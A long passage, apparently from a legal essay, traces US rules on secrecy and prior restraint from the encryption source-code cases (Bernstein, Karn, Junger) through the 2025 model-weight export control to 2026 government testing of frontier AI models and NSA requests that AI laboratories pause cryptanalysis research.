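Justice Brennan reasoned that because "the censor's business is to censor", a board may care less about free expression than an independent court would. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case. An exhibitor may also give up on a film if defending it means long litigation. In the one reported case that gave dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final ruling took six. Brennan contrasted this with a New York law on obscene books, under which a judge had to decide within two days of the hearing.

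The safeguards are procedural, so a licensing law that includes all of them still needs a valid ground for refusing a licence. For films, that ground was usually obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect.

### Bernstein and the Snuffle code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is impractical to reverse. He thought this distinction was absurd because it was easy to build a cipher out of a hash function, and he designed a system called Snuffle to prove it.

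Bernstein wanted to publish three items about Snuffle, his encryption method: a paper containing the mathematics, the source code, and instructions in English for programming a computer to carry it out. The code took up less than four printed pages and could not encrypt anything because he had left out the hash function. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three items. After he sued, it said that the paper had never been subject to export controls.

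Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she found that the ITAR licensing rules for encryption software were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton had meanwhile moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too. Patel struck them down in August 1997, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software.

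The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling by two votes to one. Source code is the human-readable form of a program, and another program must translate it into object code before a machine can run it. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

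The government did not seriously dispute this. It argued that it was controlling what the code does, and that the ideas in the code were irrelevant. Fletcher answered that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the argument would then let the government license speech itself.

The panel found that the rules failed the *Freedman* test. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the Department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". No court could review the final decision. The only standard for a licence was whether the export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, which left officials almost unlimited discretion.

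Fletcher called the holding narrow. The panel did not say that all software is expressive, gave no opinion on object code, and did not decide whether the rules were content-based. It also did not apply Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, because the government had not argued that publishing the code would directly and immediately endanger the country.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use code to express ideas, but thought that most people who export encryption code want to keep messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He considered the code "more like conduct than speech". He thought the exemption for printed articles containing code showed that the rules were aimed at a tool. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were invalid as applied to him, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Nelson was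 probably right about ordinary users. But Bernstein had given the court extensive expert evidence that programmers often use source code to communicate, and the government had offered nothing to rebut it.

The May opinion lasted less than five months, though writers still cite it as settled law. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Their order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion. The larger panel never ruled, because the government changed the regulations and the case went back to Patel. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, even in the Ninth Circuit.

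### Karn and the diskette

Philip Karn, an engineer, brought a narrower case. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the source code of many ciphers, and Karn wanted to export the book and a diskette containing the code. In March 1994 the State Department decided that the book was in the public domain and needed no ITAR licence. In a letter that May, the State Department (1994) ruled that the diskette was a defence article, partly because its files did not exactly match the book. Anyone abroad could still buy the book and type in the code.

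Karn relied on the Justice Department's opinions. The State Department replied in June 1995 that those opinions concerned technical data, whereas it was controlling the diskette because the diskette could "function to encrypt communications". This was a fair reading of the opinions, which had dealt with information, not working software. It also meant that a researcher who wrote an idea in a programming language could lose the protection the Justice Department had described.

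Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's suit in March 1996. He assumed, without deciding, that source code is speech and applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a man's conviction for burning his draft card. This test, a form of intermediate scrutiny, is easier to meet than strict scrutiny. The government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule may restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Richey thought that limiting the spread of encryption products abroad met the test. In 1997, after control of encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question.

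### Junger's web site

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. He wanted to put encryption programs he had written on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed an export licence. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, code included, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled software.

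Junger sued without applying for a licence. In 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him, holding that encryption code is "inherently functional" and that the First Amendment did not protect it. Gwin treated the rules as content-neutral and did not let Junger challenge them as a prior restraint on everyone.

The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The judges thought that what code can do should affect how far the government may regulate it, not whether it is speech. They discussed intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural". They did not apply it because the export rules had changed since oral argument, and they sent the case back for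 the lower court to consider the new rules.

### How the dispute ended

The new rules, which took effect on 14 January 2000, let people export publicly available encryption source code without waiting for a licence, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they released it. Karn wrote on his page, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, that he let the court dismiss his suit as moot because "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

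Junger settled because he did not want to risk his victory in the Sixth Circuit, he explained in a comment reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*.

Bernstein continued the case for almost four more years, arguing that the new rules still interfered with his work. In October 2002 the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of the rules, according to a press release that McCullagh circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed* (2002). A year later Patel dismissed the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes her ruling that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". He answered that he hoped the government would keep its promises.

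*Junger* is therefore the only appellate ruling from the three cases that still stands. It establishes that source code is protected speech in the Sixth Circuit, but the court did not decide which licensing rules would be valid. The government avoided a final judgment on its powers, much as it had in the *Progressive* case, though this time it first gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted.

### The exclusions that protect open science

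Most scientists did not have to join this fight, because the export rules exclude most open research. The policy behind the exclusions grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining military technology from American universities. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which includes Wallerstein's account of cryptography.

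The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for little of it. According to a later National Research Council summary, the panel concluded that "security by secrecy" would weaken American technology and eventually harm national security. The panel wanted most university research to remain open and the government to classify the few results that needed protection. For a small category of research in between, it would have allowed limited contract terms, such as time for an agency to comment on a manuscript.

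President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, agencies must use classification to control such research at universities and laboratories with federal funding when national security requires control. They may not otherwise restrict it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, reaffirmed the policy in November 2001.

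The directive has limited force. It is a presidential policy, which a later president may withdraw, and its exception for statutes lets Congress override it. Its rule on classification concerns federally funded work, so it does not cover research that a company pays for itself.

The EAR protect a wider group through two exclusions, which apply to companies as well as universities. The exclusion for published information covers unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also lets authors who intend to publish a manuscript send it to co-authors, editors and reviewers abroad. To qualify, encryption software must also have publicly available source code, and since 2021 authors have had to notify the government only if it uses non-standard cryptography.

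The exclusion for fundamental research lets a laboratory discuss results with foreign colleagues before publication. It applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a manuscript for its own confidential data or for patentable inventions, but researchers who let the sponsor veto publication generally lose the exclusion. The ITAR have similar exclusions, but their fundamental research exclusion covers only universities and colleges in the United States.

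Under these rules, unlike under the Atomic Energy Act, publication usually ends the government's control over information.

### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with advanced chips, but it also created the first export control written for AI model weights. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant for the largest models of the time. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most foreign recipients, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries.

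The control did not apply to published weights, because the Department judged that the benefits of allowing publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted unpublished models less powerful than the best published one, since controlling them would have achieved little. A developer could have needed a licence to send weights to a single foreign customer, but not to post the same weights publicly. This followed from the exclusion for published information and avoided the constitutional dispute that encryption code had caused, though it looks odd as a security measure.

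Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it, so developers never had to apply for licences under the weights control. The department promised a replacement but did not issue one with the announcement. Weights remained under the general export rules, including those on embargoed countries and on help with weapons programmes. The January control had applied to the weights themselves, so a paper reporting what a model could do would not have needed a licence under it.

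## Secret government testing of AI models in 2026

A year after it abandoned the Biden administration's export control on model weights, the Trump administration set up a system for examining frontier models before release. It has kept most of the system secret, including the tests and the terms it offers companies. No known part of the system forbids laboratories from publishing their own findings, but those that take part may give up some of that freedom.

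### What the June order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

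The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" (outside organisations given early access) receive it, and help choose those partners.

President Trump cited no particular statute in the order, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". He also said he did not intend to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing, publishing or releasing models. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, objected on behalf of the nonprofit Protect Democracy that the system has no legal authority at all. This objection goes too far if companies are really free to refuse. A president needs no special law to let agencies test a model that its owner has offered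 them, but would need one to make the owner hand it over.

Whether companies are free to refuse is disputed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it had to disable both models for everyone. It reached an agreement with the administration after 18 days of negotiation. In a letter that CyberScoop quoted, a group of senators complained that officials had justified the controls by citing an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

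Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also spoke to Semafor of a "de facto licensing regime." This evidence mostly concerns model releases. Apart from the government's requests about encryption research, there is no public sign that officials have similarly pressured a laboratory not to describe what its model can do.

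### The halt to public reports

Until that summer, the public could read some of the government's findings in reports by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tested models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause these reports while agencies carried out the new order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that in May the Commerce Department had already removed from its website a section on CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

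Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who valued the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, asked the White House on 30 June to let it publish again (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest work (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). His wording suggests that the centre was still releasing something about Chinese models, so the halt may not have been total.

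The secrecy had not ended by November. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

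On 28 October, the company Scale AI publicly released DualChem, a set of tests for the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it the first to come out of Scale's partnership with the centre. The centre's private partners can apparently still publish some joint work, though a set of tests is less sensitive than the government's assessment of a particular company's model.

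### The unpublished framework and the lawsuit

On 3 August the White House announced it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, but would not disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The three companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models. Meta reportedly joined the same three companies at a briefing on 4 August, but the government has published no list of participants.

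Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government relied on. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

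The science office soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that he could learn little from them except that two officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. Later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower request.

On 30 October the government refused that request as well. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and supplied only an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises:

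| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privileged advice |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

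The index shows that officials were clearing partners by 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework and one day before OpenAI announced its limited release. It also shows that they drew the names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so the government has learned who some of the laboratories' customers are. The only record the government identified on the legal basis for the system is a draft order containing lawyers' discussion, which it treats as privileged.

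Some of the government's grounds look stronger than others. The national security exemption applies only to records that officials have properly classified. The June order classified the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials must therefore have classified at least part of the framework by a separate decision. The 2015 cybersecurity statute protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government. It does not obviously cover a document the government wrote itself. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these claims by early November.

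The public therefore still does not know what a company promises when it joins. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other gaps, including which models the framework covers and whether member companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters to developers that also let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models.

### Why withholding these findings is not a prior restraint

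The First Amendment does not give the public a general right to government information, as Chief Justice Burger wrote in *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a case about a broadcaster's access to a county jail. When officials tell a government testing centre to stop issuing reports, they are deciding what the government itself will publish.

The centre's scientists could not easily object on their own behalf either, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect statements public employees make as part of their official duties. Protect Democracy therefore had to rely on FOIA, an ordinary statute that Congress can widen or narrow.

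The halt also leaves a laboratory free to test its own model and publish the score. Its position changes if it accepts the government's classified assessments, which the June order allows officials to share with developers and researchers "as appropriate". To see classified information, a person normally needs a security clearance, a reason to know it and a signed nondisclosure agreement, and the company usually has to sign a security agreement.

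Developers may also sign an agreement to take part. The order makes the government's access to a model subject to "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements". The natural reading is that these terms protect the developer by stopping officials from leaking its model. They could also include a promise by the developer not to disclose what the government finds, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the framework.

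### The law on secrecy by agreement

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without the agency's review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Snepp, without hearing oral argument, because he had denied the agency its chance to check. The Court gave the government all his profits from the book.

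The Court did not apply the heavy presumption against prior restraint from the Pentagon Papers case. It reasoned in a footnote that, even without an express agreement, the CIA could have imposed "reasonable restrictions" on employees' speech to protect substantial government interests. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the Court was enforcing a kind of prior restraint on a citizen's right to criticise the government.

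In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials and service members challenged the current system of prepublication review, which requires authors to submit manuscripts to an agency before publishing them. They argued that the rules at the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were vague, gave reviewers too much discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Similar faults had led courts to strike down the encryption export rules in *Bernstein*, but Bernstein, unlike these plaintiffs, had never promised the government anything. The Fourth Circuit held the prepublication review rules reasonable under *Snepp* and upheld the dismissal of the suit. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

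In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington limited agreements of this kind, holding that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. An author may have to submit a whole manuscript, but the agency can require the removal only of what is properly classified.

### How far an agreement reaches a company and its staff

*Snepp* depends on the special trust the government places in an intelligence officer. A laboratory that lets the NSA test its model is in a different position because it built the model and supplies most of the information itself. No court has decided whether the lenient "reasonable restrictions" test would apply to such a laboratory.

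Federal security rules bar defence contractors from releasing even unclassified information about a classified contract without approval. A laboratory that tested models under such a contract would need approval before publishing any paper about that work.

The Ninth Circuit gave a company somewhat more protection in *Twitter v. Garland* (2023). Twitter, which had signed no promise of secrecy, wanted to publish the exact number of national security demands for user data it had received. The court applied strict scrutiny, but the government still won. A laboratory would have a better case for publishing tests of its own model because, unlike Twitter's numbers, the results do not come from the government's own secret demands.

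An employee who signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government is personally bound by it, even after leaving the company. A colleague who has signed nothing and seen nothing secret has no such obligation, but the employer can still stop that colleague from publishing. Companies routinely require staff to promise confidentiality, and the First Amendment does not restrict private employers. If a laboratory's managers agree with an agency to keep a subject confidential, they can stop hundreds of researchers who never dealt with the government from publishing on it, without any official giving an order that a court could review.

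The Constitution also limits the government's bargaining power. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a condition that required groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may set terms for a programme it funds, but it may not use them to control what participants say outside that programme. A laboratory could cite the decision against a secrecy clause that covered all its research on a subject, though the case concerned a compelled statement rather than a promise of silence.

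### When a laboratory and a tester get the same result

Suppose a laboratory finds that its unreleased model breaks into a simulated company network in 12 of 20 attempts. During the 30-day access period, NSA testers run a similar exercise, also get 12 out of 20, and classify their result. The laboratory wants to put its own figure in the public report that developers usually issue with a new model.

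The laboratory can publish its figure if it has signed no agreement and seen none of the NSA's work. Officials have no power to classify the figure, because it is privately owned. A warning from the NSA that "12 out of 20" is classified would not change this.

The laboratory's position is weaker if some of its staff have read the NSA's result under a nondisclosure agreement. The laboratory would argue that it is publishing what it already knew, not what it learned from the NSA. Two Supreme Court cases support that distinction. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Court let a judge stop a newspaper from publishing what it had learned through pretrial discovery, partly because the newspaper could still publish the same facts if it got them elsewhere. In *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), the Court held that Florida could not permanently forbid a grand jury witness to reveal his own testimony,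 but it did not decide whether the state could forbid him to reveal what he had learned from the proceedings.

The laboratory would need to prove that its knowledge came first. Dated logs would help, as would keeping the people who write the public report away from the NSA's results. The argument gets much weaker if the team changes its tests after reading the NSA's, because the new score may depend on classified information. Staff who have seen both results could also lose their clearances or be prosecuted if they make a mistake about which one they are describing.

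If the laboratory has also promised to submit anything it publishes about the model's cyber abilities, *Snepp* suggests that it must submit the report before publication, even if the laboratory produced every figure itself. The agency should have no ground for removing those figures, because they are not classified. But the laboratory might have to wait for an answer while competitors release their models, and it might drop a line from the report rather than sue an agency whose goodwill it needs. The choice could be harder where another law requires the laboratory to publish safety information.

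If NSA reviewers asked the laboratory to remove only the score of 12 out of 20, they would reveal that the agency's own result was similar, much as the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed that Morland's article was essentially correct. To avoid this, the agency would have to object to some harmless figures as well, or ask the laboratory to leave out the whole subject.

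## Encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

According to several news reports, the NSA asked AI laboratories in the autumn of 2026 to suspend research on cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption, and at least some of them did. By 7 December no agency had published an order or named a statute that would have compelled them to do so. The laboratories also kept their most serious findings secret, so the outcome was partly what a born-classified rule would have produced, although no such rule covered the work.

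### From private reports to a public warning

According to VandeHei's report, which interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* reproduced on LessWrong, the companies began private talks with officials in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption.

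On 2 December, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said publicly that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. Such computers could break much of today's public-key encryption if they can be built large enough. In June the President had given agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

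One reason to hurry, according to the NSA's press release, is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the advice the same day.

Two other government bodies commented on 3 December. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, said in a statement that evening that it had assessed research results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws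 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

In their joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government's warning referred to weaknesses their researchers had found. They said they had reported these promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They also brought forward the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. The White House promoted the statement on social media.

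### What the companies and agencies kept secret

In the joint statement, which Anthropic published, the two companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, are mathematical, and do not affect the post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms or the models that found the weaknesses, and they said they would not publish their methods or exact discovery dates. Paoletto noted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA was no more specific on 2 December. In its guidance, the agency listed some encryption methods for operators to remove, but it did not say that anyone had broken them, and these methods already lacked approval for national security systems.

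People outside the two companies and the NSA also know the details. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details. Soghoian (2026), an independent cybersecurity expert, wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the people who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He did not say what form these promises took. If some of them are nondisclosure agreements with the government, *Snepp* would make them much easier to enforce than an order against someone who had made no such agreement.

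Outsiders cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The British agency's confirmation helps a little, since it comes from a second government with its own cryptographers, but that government learned of the discovery from the NSA. Soghoian pointed out that NIST's statement of confidence seemed to concern Anthropic's published research and did not address the private disclosures. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price after the announcement, and people with partial information began guessing. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

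### The evidence for a pause

As of 7 December, no official or company had publicly confirmed that the NSA asked for a pause in cryptography research. The evidence comes from four news reports based on unnamed sources, which *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) lists in chronological order. *The Information* was first, reporting that OpenAI had kept its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. On 3 December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Axios and Reuters followed on 6 December.

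Reuters gave the most detail, in a story that Geo News also ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had effectively stopped in November, and one of the two said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

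All four news organisations report that the NSA made a request, and it's unlikely that they all invented it. They may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent reports would be. The scope of the pause is unclear. Anthropic published new research on lattice cryptography on 30 November, weeks after its pause reportedly began. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the NSA may have asked it to stop only some kinds of research.

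Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to confirming government involvement on the record. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said that how companies conduct such work and "who sees what when" was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". This suggests officials had made some demands, but Altman did not say whether they had asked for a pause or what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

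### The rules the NSA was considering

The same two people told Reuters that the NSA was weighing three longer-term restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need US government security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings from AI code-breaking, before anyone else saw them.
- AI companies would limit the ability of commercial users to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

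Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Reuters wrote that a clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s. By 7 December the NSA had neither published nor commented on the proposals.

The comparison with nuclear secrecy is therefore between a statute that has been in force for decades and a plan that two anonymous people described:

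| Feature | Restricted Data | Reported NSA proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Atomic Energy Act | Unknown |
| Start of secrecy | Creation of the information | Unknown |
| People covered | Everyone | People in the AI industry and users of commercial models |
| Clearance for private researchers | Not clearly required | Required for sensitive work |
| Duty to report | Within about six months, for certain inventions and discoveries | Before anyone else sees a significant finding |
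| Limits on tools | Separate controls on nuclear materials | Limits on what commercial models will do |
| Penalties | Prison, fines and injunctions | None reported |
| Route to publication | Declassification by the Department of Energy | None reported |

The reported clearance proposal could be stricter than the nuclear rule in one important respect, because it would bar a cryptographer without a clearance from even starting work. An engineer without a clearance can apparently design a centrifuge at home and faces limits only on sharing the design.

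Classification would affect foreign researchers most, because American security clearances normally go only to citizens and the AI companies employ experts from all over the world. A Reuters source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if it were classified. That would be very close to a born-classified rule. But the government cannot ordinarily classify information it does not own or control, so officials would need either a new statute or contracts that put the companies' research under government control. Contracts would be easier, as they were for the Atomic Energy Commission.

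Giving the NSA a first look at findings would not by itself make them secret. The public would lose almost nothing if a laboratory only had to send a finding to the agency an hour before posting it. But if the laboratory had to wait for a reply and the agency had no deadline, it would in effect need the agency's permission to publish. In the NSA's voluntary review of the 1980s, journals received papers at the same time as the agency, which the agency disliked. A first look would also prevent that.

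Much would depend on how "significant" is defined. Researchers often cannot tell at first whether a mathematical shortcut threatens any real system, and they normally find out by asking other experts. A strict duty to show the NSA first would make them ask the agency instead.

The limits on commercial users concern what a tool does. They have no equivalent in the treatment of born-classified information and are more like the government's control of plutonium. Of the three proposals, this is the only one with documentary evidence that something similar is already happening. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and they presented this as their own decision.

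### Results that Anthropic published

Anthropic published some of its cryptographic discoveries in 2026. On 28 July it published two results from Claude Mythos, a model it had not yet released. One was an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). Anthropic published two more discoveries that autumn, around the time of the reported pause.

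The first finding concerned elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used in public-key encryption. Engineers generate some of these curves from a starting number called a seed. The NSA supplied the seeds for a set of curves that became an American standard in 2000 and never explained where it got them. Some people suspected that it had picked numbers that gave it a hidden way in. On 16 October, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had traced the seeds in under half an hour to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. The finding made a deliberate back door much less plausible and gave attackers nothing to use.

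The second weakness concerned lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several post-quantum methods rely on certain problems about these grids being hard to solve, such as finding the shortest step between two points. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits*, reported that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical shortcut. This was potentially more serious than the seeds, because governments were telling everyone to adopt lattice-based encryption.

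*How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes how Anthropic released this result in stages. In November, Anthropic privately showed its findings to several cryptographers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of respected specialists, examined the proposed attack and found that it would need more computation than attacks already known against the two main post-quantum standards. Anthropic had also shown the work to the US government before publishing it on 30 November. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but should reduce long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. The review group published its own assessment at the same time.

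Even this careful release caused some alarm. *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and Knodel thought the review group's new website, which promised a statement, fed the rumours. She blamed people who would not wait for the disclosure. But the secrecy lasted only a few weeks and ended with papers that any cryptographer could check.

Anthropic seems to have decided case by case whether to publish, based on what each discovery could do. It published the seeds because they endangered nobody, and it published the lattice attack after outside experts confirmed that it was impractical. It withheld the weaknesses that affect systems now in use. Under a born-classified rule for encryption weaknesses, the lattice attack would have been secret from the start because of its subject, and Anthropic could have broken the law by showing it to the cryptographers who established that it was harmless.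 If the rule covered all data "concerning" the design of encryption, as the nuclear definition does for weapons, it might also have covered the seeds, and so kept secret a discovery that cleared the NSA of a long-standing suspicion.

### Who should decide

Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought encryption was a special case because the government has a strong interest in it. This view has some merit, because a company cannot know which of its discoveries would expose American military traffic or which foreign systems the NSA can already read. VandeHei also argued that no federal agency other than the NSA has the skill and staff to test the most capable models or handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

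According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The laboratories are responsible for their own security, and every new discovery adds to what they have to protect. If most of the internet will rely on vulnerable methods for several more years, one can reasonably argue that nobody should look for more weaknesses until those methods are replaced.

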